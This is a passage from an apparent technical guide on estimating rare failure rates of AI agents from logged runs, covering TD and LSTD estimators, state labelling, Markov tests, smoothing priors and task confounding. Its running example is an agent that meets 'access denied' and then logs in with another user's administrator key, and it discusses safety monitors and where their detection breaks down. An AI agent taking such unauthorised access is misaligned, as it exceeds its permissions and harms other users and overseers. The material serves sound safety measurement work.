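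Chemists have the same problem when they simulate molecules. A protein can stay in one shape for far longer than a computer can simulate, so a simulation rarely shows it changing to another. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) defines the central quantity in this field, the committor, as the probability that a molecule in a given configuration reaches the product state before the reactant state. It is 1 in the product state and 0 in the reactant state. For an agent, u is the committor, with the failure state as the product and the safe end as the reactant.

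Chemists call their version of the direct average "shooting". They launch many simulations from one configuration and count how many reach the product before the reactant. Weare and Dinner note that the standard error is largest when the true probability is ½, which marks the transition state that interests chemists most. Agent failure probabilities are near zero, where the problem is the size of the error relative to the probability.

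The committor is hard to estimate by any method because it is most informative in the region between the two end states, which ordinary simulations rarely visit (Du, He and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*). Using step-to-step transitions can still help. In *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions*, Lucente, Rolland and colleagues (2021) studied two toy systems, one of them a six-variable model of the atmosphere. They found that computing the committor from a Markov chain learned from the data was more precise than averaging the recorded outcomes of nearby points.

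### Why complete runs give back the direct average

In the worked example, the transition model and the direct average, 11/10,000, both give a rate of 0.0011. They agree because arrivals at each state balance departures from it.

Let s(j) be the number of runs that start in state j, and N(j) the number of moves out of it. Every visit to j begins either with the start of a run or with a move from another step. If all runs are complete, every visit to a non-final state also ends with a move out of it. The number of moves from i to j is N(i)Q(i,j), because Q(i,j) is the logged proportion. So for each non-final state,

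N(j) = s(j) + Σᵢ N(i)Q(i,j)

Writing N and s as row vectors, this becomes N(I − Q) = s, and therefore N = s(I − Q)⁻¹. The number of failures that the model predicts for the logged runs is

s u = s(I − Q)⁻¹R = N R = Σᵢ N(i)R(i)

Each term N(i)R(i) is the number of logged moves from state i to failure. The sum is therefore k, the number of failures in the log. Dividing it by the number of runs, n, gives the direct average, k/n.

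This derivation doesn't use the Markov assumption, so the result holds for any choice of states, however crude, and any mixture of tasks. Even a bad transition model therefore gives the right overall rate for the logged mix. For the same reason, the model adds no precision. The relative error for the whole log is still about 30%, and the estimate is zero if the log contains no failures. A positive estimate from a log with no failures must come from something other than the observed counts, usually smoothing, which adds small artificial counts to the table.

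Analysts can also use the equality as a quick test of their code. When the runs are complete and the estimate uses raw counts and the log's starting states, any difference from k/n beyond rounding comes from a bug.

Grünewälder and Obermayer prove a more general version and credit the original finding to Singh and Sutton (1996). Without discounting, which counts later rewards for less than earlier ones, LSTD and the direct average give the same value for a state whenever every run that carries information about that value passes through the state. They call this condition the Full Information Criterion. The overall failure rate meets it because the rate can be treated as the value of an imagined starting state that comes before the first step of every run.

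An improvement may be possible when the criterion fails, which occurs when runs that never visited a state still provide information about what happens after it. This happens when the question is about one starting state and runs from other starting states later join the same path.

### Runs that a limit cut short

The equality also fails when the log contains incomplete runs. Suppose a step limit stops 400 of the 1,400 runs immediately after the refusal, and eight of the other 1,000 fail. Treating the stopped runs as safe gives 8/10,000, or 0.0008, when the true rate is 0.00109. Leaving them out gives 8/9,600, or 0.00083, which is only slightly closer, because all the omitted runs had reached the dangerous state.

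The transition model can use the stopped runs up to the point where they stopped. All 10,000 runs contribute to the estimated chance of meeting a refusal, which is 0.14. Only the 1,000 runs that continued after a refusal contribute to the estimated chance of failing from there, which is 0.008. The product, 0.00112, is the estimated chance that a run meets a refusal and then fails.

The balance of arrivals and departures shows what the model is doing. If c(j) runs stop in state j without reaching an end, the predicted number of failures becomes

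s u = k + Σⱼ c(j)u(j)

Here that is 8 + 400 × 0.008 = 11.2 failures in 10,000 runs. The total is the number of failures that occurred plus the number expected from the stopped runs if they had continued. If the log contained no failures, u would be zero everywhere and the estimate would still be zero.

This estimate assumes that the stopped runs are like the others in the same state, which isn't always plausible. A limit on the number of steps is more likely to stop an agent that keeps trying after a refusal than one that gives up. If persistent agents are also the ones that look for another user's key, the estimate of 0.00112 is too low.

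Cheng and Weare regard the ability to use incomplete runs as a basic difference between TD and the direct average. TD can learn from segments of any length, even a single step, while the direct average needs complete runs. TD can therefore also learn from segments that start midway through a task, and a later section uses such segments to collect more data where the log has little.

### A third task with only 100 runs

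The largest improvements come from questions about particular starting states. Suppose the log also contains 100 runs of a third task, data analysis (task C), and that 10% of them reach "access denied". Suppose too that every task has the same chance of failing from there, 0.0078. (In the running example the chances are 0.001 for coding and 0.02 for system administration, so this is a different and friendlier world.)

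The true failure rate for data analysis is then 0.1 × 0.0078 = 0.00078. A direct average of 100 runs is almost useless for estimating it. The expected number of failures is 0.078, so about 92% of such logs contain none and give an estimate of zero. Most of the others contain one failure and give an estimate of 0.01, nearly thirteen times too high. The relative error of the direct average is about 360%.

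The transition model can do much better if each task has its own "working" state but all tasks share "access denied". The estimate for data analysis is then the product of two proportions:

- the share of the 100 data analysis runs that met a refusal
- the share of all refusals, from any task, that led to an unauthorised action

About 1,410 refusals now contribute to the second proportion, instead of ten. The squared relative error of the first proportion is 0.9/(0.1 × 100) = 0.09. For the second it is 0.9922/(0.0078 × 1,410), which is also about 0.09. For a product of two independent proportions, the squared relative error is the sum of the two plus their product, so

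relative error = √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.09) ≈ 43%

A direct average would need about 6,800 data analysis runs to be this precise. The table compares the two methods for each task and for the whole log.

| | Runs | True rate if all tasks fail equally often from "access denied" | Relative error, direct average | Relative error, shared "access denied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: routine coding | 9,000 | 0.00078 | 38% | 30% |
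| Task B: system administration | 1,000 | 0.0039 | 51% | 30% |
| Task C: data analysis | 100 | 0.00078 | 358% | 43% |
| Whole log | 10,100 | 0.00109 | 30% | 30% |

The last row shows the equality again. Sharing the state doesn't improve the estimate for the log as a whole, because it adds no failures. It lets each task's estimate use all of the roughly eleven failures in the log. More runs of the other tasks would further reduce the relative error for data analysis, but could not bring it below 30%, because only data analysis runs show how often refusals occur in that task.

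The estimate depends on how the analyst labels the states. If all tasks also shared one "working" state, the model would give every task the same failure rate. If the label were "access denied during data analysis", only ten refusals would count and the estimate would be the direct average again. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this trade-off with a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout. Pooling the checkout data makes the estimated sales rate for each page much more precise. But the pooled estimate is biased if the page a customer saw affects whether they complete the purchase after reaching the checkout. A later section covers the corresponding bias in agent logs.

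### How much pooling helps

Cheikhi and Russo give an exact measure of the improvement for large logs. For a starting state s and a later state s′, they define a coupling coefficient:

C(s, s′) = expected visits to s′ that come after a visit to s, divided by all expected visits to s′

For data analysis and "access denied", this coefficient is 10/1,410, or 0.7%, because the other 99.3% of refusals come from different tasks. The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, C(s), is a weighted average of these coefficients over all the states that a run starting in s may visit. Each state's weight is proportional to the expected number of visits to it from s, multiplied by the variance of the next state's value. A state therefore counts for more when the next step from it makes a large difference to the chance of failure.

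They prove that, as the number of runs grows, the mean squared error of the TD estimate divided by that of the direct average approaches C(s). A coefficient of 1 means that TD gives no improvement, and 0.01 means that its mean squared error is a hundred times smaller.

In the data analysis example, "access denied" has 99.3% of the weight because almost all the uncertainty about a run's outcome is resolved there. The task's own "working" state has the remaining 0.7%, with a coefficient of 1 because only data analysis runs visit it. The weighted average of the coefficients is about 0.014, so the squared error should be about 71 times smaller. This reduces the relative error from 358% to 42%. The 43% calculated above includes a small extra term that disappears in larger logs.

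The same theory gives a standard error that an analyst can calculate from any transition table:

variance of u(s) ≈ Σᵢ v(i)² σ²(i)/N(i)

Here v(i) is the expected number of visits to state i from s, an entry of (I − Q)⁻¹. N(i) is the number of logged moves out of i, and σ²(i) is the variance of u at the state reached by the next move from i, where u is 1 at failure and 0 at a safe end. The formula shows which states the log covers too thinly. Like the normal interval for a direct average, it is unreliable when the estimate is based on only a few failures, and it doesn't account for errors in the Markov assumption.

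Cheikhi and Russo checked the theory on simulated chains. In one experiment, they simulated 2,000 runs that passed through successive layers of five states each. With 120 layers, the squared error of TD was about one-fifth that of the direct average. This is about what one would expect if each of the five starting states supplied a fifth of the visits to every later state.

Another experiment varied how soon runs from different starting states reached a shared state. When they reached it after one step, TD was much more precise. The advantage shrank as the shared state came later, and when the runs shared only the end state, the two methods gave identical estimates. For agents, this means TD has an advantage only if tasks reach a shared state before the dangerous moment. If two tasks share only the state "writing the final report", and the risk of an unauthorised action has passed by then,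 data from one can't improve the estimate for the other.

The improvement is even larger for the difference in value between two starting states. In the layered experiment, TD's squared error for this difference was up to 100 times smaller. Once two runs reach the same state, the model assigns them the same value from then on, so any error in that value cancels in the subtraction. In the three-task example, the estimated ratio between two tasks' failure rates depends only on how often each task meets a refusal. This makes the comparison precise, but it also prevents the model from detecting any difference between the tasks in what happens after a refusal.

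Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning*, study a version of TD that works in rounds. Each round collects the same number of new segments from every state and then updates all the values together. They prove that after many rounds the variance of this method is no larger than that of the direct average, for any segment length. They attribute this to TD effectively averaging over more independent runs, because the segments end in different states whose values come from different data.

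If all the segments from a state end in the same place, this advantage disappears. Pan and Schölkopf showed this with a chain of eight states. When every move was predictable, TD had the same error as the direct average. When they added a 25% chance of staying in place at each step, the segments ended in different states and TD's error fell, even though the process was more random.

The improvement in the data analysis example is still very large, even though every refusal leads to the same shared state, because a shared state in an agent log collects steps from every task. "Access denied" has 141 times as many visits as data analysis alone would supply. In Pan and Schölkopf's setting, each state gets the same number of segments per round, so a shared state has no more data than the states before it.

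All of these comparisons are for the long run. Grünewälder and Obermayer show that if runs never return to a state they have left, LSTD is unbiased and has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator, even in a small log. Agents often return to earlier states, for example when they retry a failed command. LSTD is then typically biased for particular starting states, though the bias shrinks exponentially as the number of runs grows. Grünewälder and Obermayer found that with loops and few runs, either LSTD or the direct average can have the smaller error.

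### When a failure takes several steps

In the examples so far, the rare part of a failure is a single move, from "access denied" to "unauthorised action". Estimating a probability of 0.0078 for one move requires roughly a thousand observations of the move's starting state, whatever method of calculation is used. Estimation is easier when a failure is a series of moves, each only moderately unlikely.

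Suppose an agent fails only if it makes four moves in a row: it starts looking for credentials, finds someone else's, opens the file and uses the key. At each step, it makes the next move with probability 0.1, and otherwise the run ends safely. The failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, and a direct average needs about 111,000 runs for a relative error of 30%.

Suppose the analyst has 400 observed moves out of each of the four states before failure, 1,600 in all. Each proportion of 0.1 then has a relative error of 15%, and their product has a relative error of about 31%. The analyst now needs 1,600 single moves instead of 111,000 runs.

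This is consistent with the equality for complete runs, because the saving depends on having segments that start in the last state before failure. Only one complete run in a thousand reaches that state, so collecting 400 moves out of it would take about 400,000 complete runs.

Cheng and Weare prove a general result of this kind for data made up of independent short segments. Let n now be the number of states. When LSTD is used to estimate the probability of reaching a rare state, its squared relative error is at most a constant times n³ divided by the number of segments, so the number of segments needed for a given relative error grows no faster than n³. The amount of data needed for the direct average can grow exponentially with n.

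The theorem has three assumptions. Each is a condition that must hold with the same constants as the number of states grows.

1. Segments start in every non-final state, and each of these states has at least a share α/n of the starts. An even spread is the ideal case.
2. Moves with a probability of at least c are enough to connect every non-final state to every other state, including the final ones.
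3. Moves between distant states are very unlikely. Distance here means the number of moves of probability c or more that it takes to get from one state to the other.

The second assumption is the hardest for agent logs to satisfy. It rules out failures that happen in a single rare transition, because the constant in the bound grows quickly as c gets smaller. It also requires routes back from later states to earlier ones. The four-move example has no such routes, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, although the arithmetic shows the same effect. Agents that back out of a dead end and try something else come closer to meeting this requirement.

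Cheng and Weare show that, with their three assumptions, LSTD keeps the relative error of its answer under control even when a run typically takes a very long time to end, because the entries for rare moves in a table of counted moves have small absolute errors. These errors are small because the variance of an estimated proportion is proportional to the probability, or slightly less. Standard theory for systems of equations suggests that LSTD should fail on such problems, since small errors in the transition matrix can grow into very large errors in the solution, but that is a worst-case result for arbitrary errors.

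The experiments use a line of n = 20, 40 or 80 states, where each step moves to a neighbouring state or stays put. The process tends to linger near the two ends and in the middle. The experiments estimate how likely the process is to reach the far end before the near one, and how long it takes to reach either. Each run used 10n³ one-step segments, with starting points spread evenly across the line, and there were 30,000 runs. For both estimates, LSTD's squared relative error, scaled by the number of segments, grew more slowly than n³ as the line got longer, while the direct average's grew exponentially.

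Their formulas also indicate how large the difference is. With 80 states, each move towards the far end has a probability of at least 13%, but a process that starts next to the near end has only about three chances in ten million of reaching the far end before the near end. A direct average would need about 40 million runs from that state to estimate this probability with a relative error of 30%, while LSTD would need about 220,000 single steps, spread evenly along the line.

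Comparing states several steps apart, instead of one, can reduce the error. In a version of the 40-state chain that stayed in place much more often, Cheng and Weare got the smallest error with a gap of about 30 steps. As the gap grows, LSTD approaches the direct average, so the best gap is long enough for the state to change but much shorter than a complete run. Agent logs also have stretches where the state stays the same, such as ten "working" steps in a row.

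These results cover only the error from limited data, and they depend on the states satisfying the Markov assumption. If the states violate it, the estimated failure rate can be very precise and still wrong.

### Logs that rarely reach the dangerous states

Cheng and Weare repeated the experiment with starting states drawn in proportion to how much time the process naturally spends in each state, rather than spread evenly. This is the obvious way to collect data, since it resembles cutting a long record of ordinary behaviour into short pieces. The states between the regions where the process lingers then had exponentially few starts, which breaks the first assumption.

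LSTD's largest relative error across the starting states now grew exponentially with the length of the line. With 80 states, even 5.12 million segments usually left some states with no data, so the equations had no usable solution. Cheng and Weare expect somewhat different results for segments cut from one continuous record, where the starting points are correlated, but they conclude that the choice of starting states can matter a great deal.

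Most agent logs are closer to this second experiment than to the first. They consist of ordinary runs from the beginning of a task, so they contain plenty of "working" steps and very few from the states just before a failure. The equations do have a solution if the runs are complete, but the model gives a probability of zero to any move that isn't in the log. If no logged run opened another user's credential file, for example, the estimated rate leaves out every failure that begins that way.

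## Turning agent traces into states and testing the fit

The states in the worked examples so far were simple enough to pick by eye. Real logged runs, often called traces, consist of text, commands and tool outputs, so the analyst has to decide which steps count as the same state. When the runs are complete, this choice doesn't affect the estimated overall failure rate, but it does affect other estimates, such as the rate for a task with few runs.

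### Labelling the steps

The simplest label for a state is the agent's last tool or action. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, convert each message in a log into one of a small set of activities, usually the name of the tool the agent called. All steps with the same last activity share a state. The method takes milliseconds, but someone has to decide what counts as an activity. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, they grouped 175 different commands into seven categories, such as search, edit and execute.

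Another approach uses rules about accumulated risk. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and how reversible its actions are (three levels). Twelve rules reduce the 60 possible combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The first two measures never fall during a run, so the state reflects some of the run's history.

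*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead builds states from yes-or-no conditions. In its household robot example, the conditions are whether a fork is inside the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Under the model, the chance of eventually reaching the dangerous combination is 4% at the start of a run and 34% once the fork is inside.

An analyst can also let an algorithm group the steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which represents each step as a list of numbers and clusters similar steps. The numbers can come from simple features, such as the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry, or from a language model that encodes the step's text. TraceToChain tries several cluster counts and keeps the one that separates the steps best.

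The table shows three of these methods applied to the invented log from the first section, assuming the agent does everything through one command-line tool. The clusters are a guess at what the algorithm would find.

| Step | Last tool | Accumulated risk | Clustering by tool, error and retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the configuration file | Command line | Mild | Successful call |
| Sends the restart command and gets "Permission denied" | Command line | Mild | Error |
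| Logs in with an administrator's key from another user's folder | Command line | Critical | Successful call |

Only clustering separates the refusal from the step before it, and only the risk rules separate the stolen key from an ordinary command. Even under the risk rules, the login is not a violation, because a run reaches that level only if the agent has seen sensitive data or credentials, used the network and done something irreversible. An analyst interested in unauthorised access would have to add a failure state to any of the three, using a separate verdict on what the agent did.

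### Coarse and fine states

A coarse state can combine runs with very different chances of failure, as "access denied" does for coding and system administration. Finer states reduce this problem but leave fewer observations in each. Suppose an analyst uses the error messages to split the 1,400 refusals in the running example into twenty equally common kinds. Each state then has 70 refusals and, on average, about half a failure. If all the kinds are equally likely to lead to failure, the relative error of each state's estimated failure rate is about 135%, and more than half of the states will probably have no failures.

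Cho and colleagues show that very fine states can predict an agent's next activity worse than a model that ignores the agent's history. They compared their states with those from RPNI, an older algorithm that merges very few histories when it has only observed runs to learn from. For SWE-agent, RPNI produced 59,510 states and their method produced 25. They then measured how well each model predicted the next activity in new runs, using cross-entropy, the average surprise in bits (lower is better). Averaged over five datasets, the last-activity states scored 0.93 bits, the model that ignored history scored 2.44, and RPNI scored 3.40.

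However, states that predict the next step well can still omit differences that matter for safety. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data sensitivity from their states, the accuracy of next-state predictions rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They still kept data sensitivity, because without it the model cannot distinguish an agent running code with public data from one running code with stolen credentials.

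It is better to start by reading the failed runs and near misses, and creating states for the conditions that seem to come before a failure. It is easy to find a pattern in eleven failures, so the analyst should estimate the probabilities from runs that were not used to choose the states.

### Testing the Markov assumption

The usual test of the Markov assumption compares the ordinary model with a second-order model, whose probabilities depend on both the current state and the one before it. The second-order model always fits the logged runs at least as well because it has more probabilities to adjust, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

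TraceToChain uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges a model two points for each free probability. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the log-likelihoods of the two models, which measure how well they fit, and let k₁ and k₂ be their numbers of free probabilities. The system keeps the ordinary model if

2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) > 0

TraceToChain also checks completion times with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here the test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the model predicts. TraceToChain accepts a model only if it passes both tests.

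On 30 simulated sets of 300 runs from a true Markov chain, TraceToChain accepted the model every time. On 15 sets simulated from a process with second-order memory, the AIC test rejected the model every time, while the KS test never did. A model can therefore predict completion times well and still be wrong about how runs move between states.

The paper's main validation used seven more sets of synthetic runs, which imitate different agent designs. Each set had 400 runs, half for fitting and half for testing. The model predicted the share of test runs that would have succeeded by each step up to the fiftieth, and its largest error in any set was 5.3 percentage points. This is a good result for 200 test runs, where chance alone can easily produce errors of several points. But the runs were generated from Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover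 such a chain without testing whether real agents behave like one. The paper leaves tests on the raw logs of standard agent benchmarks to future work, because they would require consistent features for every step.

Evidence from actual agents suggests that their next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 invented office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. They fitted their five-level risk model to 2,375 transitions from 285 runs and kept the other 72 for testing. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those the assumption predicts, rejected the Markov assumption (p < 0.001). Adding the previous state raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%, and adding the state before that raised it to 83.6%.

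Cho and colleagues found something similar for SWE-agent. The uncertainty about its next activity was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two. Adding a third made almost no difference. A model whose state is the last activity therefore captures most, but not all, of the predictable structure.

In both studies, the extra memory didn't help detect failures. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that raises an alarm when the predicted chance of a violation within a few steps passes a threshold. With either one or two states of history, it caught 94.7% of the violating test runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Cho and colleagues found that using two activities instead of one made their failure predictions slightly worse on average. Errors in the predicted probabilities don't affect a monitor's alarms if the probabilities stay on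 the right side of the threshold, but they do affect an estimated failure rate unless they cancel out.

### How common the failures were

None of these studies tested its model on failures anywhere near as rare as one run in 10,000. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives state-by-state estimates for three of its seven agent designs, where the chance of failing on the next move ranges from 2.7% to 8.5%. The household robot that Wang and colleagues studied reached an unsafe state in 40.63% of runs without intervention.

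In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment, 186 of the 357 runs ended in a violation, including all 100 research and communication runs. Some of these may be false alarms, because the labels record that an agent sent an email after seeing sensitive data, but not whether it removed the data first. Violations were rarest in code debugging, with two in 67 runs. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.4% to 10%, so the lowest rate in the study is known only very roughly.

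Cho and colleagues used twelve public datasets and predicted failures in nine of them. Most of these failures were ordinary unsuccessful attempts, such as the 84.3% of SWE-agent runs that did not solve their task. The exception was ATBench, a safety benchmark with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs. Failures were rarest in GUI-Odyssey, a collection of phone-navigation runs, where 249 of 7,735 runs (3.2%) failed. They left this dataset out of the failure predictions because the last activity in each run reveals the outcome.

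The best result was an AUROC of 0.941, on customer service runs for a telecoms company. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high AUROC shows that the scores rank runs well, but not that the predicted failure rate is right, because dividing every score by a hundred would change the predicted rate without changing the ranking.

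### Why a good overall fit can miss a rare exit

Overall measures of fit mostly reflect common moves. In the running example, 11 of the 101,400 logged moves lead to failure. A model that gave such moves a probability of zero would still predict almost every next step just as well.

The KS test on completion times is just as insensitive. If an analyst relabels the eleven failures as safe endings, the distribution of completion times for safe runs changes by at most about 0.0011 at any point. With 10,000 runs, the test rejects a model only when the gap exceeds about 0.014. TraceToChain's version of the test leaves out failed runs.

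The AIC test can miss memory that strongly affects the chance of failure. Suppose that half of the 1,400 refusals came just after the agent read a file and half just after it ran a command, and that ten of the eleven failures followed a command. Failure after a refusal is then ten times as likely when the previous state was a command as when it was a file read. Modeling this difference increases 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) by only about 8.6.

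A model with five non-final states and two endings has 30 free probabilities, and its second-order version has up to 150, so the penalty for the 120 extra ones is 240. If the rest of the process has no memory, the other 119 would improve the fit by about 119 points by chance alone. The total improvement of about 128 is far below 240, so the ordinary model easily passes the test even though it is wrong about the most important move.

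A test of that one exit works better. If the previous state made no difference, a split as uneven as ten to one would occur only about 1% of the time. But the test needs more than five failures to reach the usual 5% threshold, because even if all five followed a command, the p-value would be about 6%. An analyst who tries many splits will also find some that look significant by chance.

Cho and colleagues measure replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that are moves the model allows. Their models scored at least 0.997 on new runs in every dataset. But replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. In the customer service datasets, failed runs made the same moves as successful ones, but at different frequencies.

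The method also discards most moves that occur exactly once in the log, to remove one-off digressions. This could remove all the evidence of a rare failure. About 37% of logs with 9,000 coding runs contain exactly one failure, and the filter would delete it whenever the state before it had other exits.

Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to see every possible move at least once. If there are r moves, and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then (1/p) ln(r/δ) runs are enough to see all of them with probability 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, with 51 moves, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 693 runs. If the rarest move appears in one run in 10,000, the number rises to about 69,300. Even that many runs might contain far too few examples of the move to estimate its probability well.

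Leaving out one of the ways a run can end causes a much larger error. Dhodapkar and Pishori's model has a state for violations but none for runs that finish safely. In the model, every run therefore ends in a violation if it continues for long enough, although only 52% of the logged runs did. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this result to their risk measures never falling, and they warn that it applies only to agents that run indefinitely. Adding a "safe end" state would remove the problem. When predicting the next five steps, they also implicitly assume that the run will last that long.

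Their pooled model also gave an agent at the "mild" level a higher chance of a violation within five steps (46.3%) than one at the "critical" level (29.5%). No measure of overall fit would have revealed this reversal. It arose mainly because "mild" steps came disproportionately from research and communication runs, all of which ended in violations, and because agents at the "critical" level usually stayed there. In models fitted separately to each kind of task, higher risk levels had higher chances of violation.

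### Failures that smoothing invents

Smoothing adds a small artificial count to every exit, so that a move missing from the log doesn't get a probability of zero. TraceToChain adds one, as do Cho and colleagues, which is called Laplace or add-one smoothing. Wang and colleagues argue that a zero would wrongly make a dangerous state look unreachable. This is a good reason to use smoothing in a monitor, where a false alarm may do little harm, but smoothing can badly distort an estimated failure rate.

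A TraceToChain model with six non-final states has eight exits from each, counting success and failure. Suppose the log contains 1,000 visits to one of these states and none led directly to failure. After adding one to each exit, the estimated chance of failure is

(0 + 1)/(1,000 + 8) = 0.00099

or about 0.1% per visit. For a run that visits the state ten times, it is 1 − (1 − 0.00099)¹⁰, or about 1%. Nothing in the log suggests that this failure is even possible. If runs average ten visits each, the 1,000 visits came from 100 runs, so smoothing has had the same effect as adding one failed run to the log.

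Add-one smoothing does the same in every well-visited state, adding about one imaginary failure however many runs the log contains. With 25 such states, a log of 10,000 runs with eleven real failures would gain about 25 imaginary ones, and the estimated rate would more than triple. Dividing the steps into finer states increases the error.

The 9,000 coding runs in the running example spent 90,000 steps in "working" and met 900 refusals. If none of the runs failed, adding one to the count for each of the four exits from each state would give an estimated failure rate of 22 per 100,000, more than twice the true rate of 10. That entire estimate would come from the two artificial failures.

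Smoothing also has a large effect when a state has few visits. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives numbers for a state called "wait" that imply one failure in 27 visits in the log. Smoothing raises the estimated failure rate from 3.7% to 5.7%.

### Choosing and checking a prior

In Bayesian terms, the artificial counts are a prior. Adding one to each exit assumes that a run is as likely to fail on its next move as to make any other given move, which hardly anyone believes about a rare failure.

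Wang and colleagues add counts only to moves that are possible. They use domain knowledge to rule out the others, such as undoing something irreversible. In the coding example, an analyst might rule out moving directly from "working" to an unauthorised action, because by definition the agent has to meet a refusal first. The only possible exits from "access denied" are then failure and a safe end, and the estimate falls from 22 to 11 per 100,000. This is close to the true rate only by luck, because the estimate would be the same if coding runs could never fail.

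A smaller artificial count is another option. The table shows its effect on a state with no recorded failures and on a state with eleven recorded failures, assuming each has eight exits.

| Count added to each exit | No failures in 1,000 visits: estimate per visit | The same, over ten visits | Eleven failures in 1,400 visits: estimate per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| 0.5 | 0.050% | 0.50% | 0.82% |
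| 0.125 | 0.012% | 0.12% | 0.79% |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.79% |

The choice of artificial count hardly matters when there are eleven failures, but when there are none, making it a hundred times smaller makes the estimate about a hundred times smaller. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the prior, so it is useful to repeat the whole calculation with several priors. If the failure rate changes a lot, the analyst should report the range and identify the states that cause the change.

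An informed prior can use evidence from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the agent. Suppose that version failed on about one in 10,000 visits to this state, and the analyst gives that evidence the weight of 1,000 visits. This adds 0.1 to the count for the failure exit and 999.9 to the combined count for the other exits. If the new version then makes 1,000 visits without a failure, its estimated failure rate per visit is 0.1/2,000, or 0.005%. The weight is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, so it also needs checking.

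The estimate should appear with an upper limit, whichever prior is used. By the rule of three, 100 runs from this state with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run. Both the smoothed estimate of 1% and a rate of zero are well within that limit.

### Resampling whole runs

TraceToChain calculates two kinds of interval for each probability. One is a Bayesian interval that treats every move out of a state as an independent observation. For the state with 1,000 visits and no failures, this interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37% per visit. It excludes zero because the prior gives failure a nonzero probability.

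The other interval comes from a bootstrap. The system draws whole runs at random from the log, with replacement, until it has as many as the log contains, and then fits the model again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. It draws whole runs because steps in the same run resemble one another. If an agent keeps retrying and is refused fifty times in a row, that is much weaker evidence than fifty refusals in separate runs. When several runs share a scenario, the analyst should draw whole scenarios for the same reason.

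The Bayesian and bootstrap methods usually gave similar results on the synthetic runs, with median interval widths that differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. But their narrowest intervals were sometimes very different. In one set, the narrowest interval was 0.029 wide for the Bayesian method and 0.008 for the bootstrap.

A likely explanation is that a move missing from the log is also missing from every resample. In the example with 1,000 visits, the smoothed estimate would therefore stay close to 0.1% each time, and the bootstrap interval would be extremely narrow even though the estimate came entirely from the prior. For exits with no recorded failures, the Bayesian interval or the rule of three is much safer.

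The bootstrap can also account for uncertainty about the states. TraceToChain normally keeps the original clusters when it resamples, but it can recluster each time. This gives somewhat wider intervals, since a step may end up in a different state.

### Adding history to the states

If the chance of failure depends on earlier steps, the analyst can make those steps part of the state. Dhodapkar and Pishori did this for their second-order monitor by turning five states into 25 pairs of current and previous state. Starting from 25 states would give 625 pairs, most of them with very little data.

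It is usually better to add history only where it might affect the failure. In the example where ten of eleven failures followed a command, splitting the "access denied" state in two gives failure probabilities of 1.4% after a command and 0.14% after reading a file. The relative errors are about 32% and 100%, so the second estimate is poor, but the model no longer assigns both situations the same failure probability. It might also help to add the number of refusals so far or whether the agent has already found a credential, because either can affect the failure many steps later.

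Longer histories help less when the cause lies outside the logged steps. An agent can read a file, run a command and meet a refusal in both a coding run and a system administration run, yet have very different chances of failing next. The recent steps may hint at the task, but only including the task in the state fully solves the problem. When the log doesn't record the task, fitting a mixture of chains can sometimes identify it from the whole run, as a later section explains.

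## How the mix of tasks biases the estimates

Confounding by task occurs when an analyst pools steps from different tasks and attributes the result to the state alone, even though the task influences both which states a run visits and whether it fails. In the running example, system administration runs meet more refusals than coding runs and are also more likely to fail after one.

A change in the task mix is a separate problem. The direct average of 0.00109 is correct for the logged mix but wrong for next month's half-and-half mix, only because the two tasks' shares differ.

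Either problem can occur alone. In the earlier example with data analysis as a third task, failure after a refusal was equally likely in every task, so pooling the refusals causes no bias. A direct average from the old mix still gives the wrong rate for a new mix. If the mix stays the same but failure is more likely after a refusal in one task than in another, the direct average is right and a pooled model gives the wrong rate for each task.

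### Pooled refusals in the running example

On average, a log of 10,000 runs from the running example contains 900 refusals from coding, which lead to 0.9 failures, and 500 from system administration, which lead to 10. The pooled chance of failing from "access denied" is therefore

(0.9 + 10)/(900 + 500) = 0.0078

No run actually has this chance of failing. The chance is 0.001 for a coding run and 0.02 for a system administration run.

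Suppose the analyst knows how often each task meets a refusal and multiplies those figures by the pooled 0.0078.

| | Chance of reaching "access denied" | True failure rate | Pooled estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A: routine coding | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00078 | 7.8 times too high |
| Task B: system administration | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0039 | 2.6 times too low |
| Logged mix (90% A, 10% B) | 0.14 | 0.00109 | 0.00109 | None |
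| Target mix (50% A, 50% B) | 0.3 | 0.00505 | 0.0023 | 2.2 times too low |

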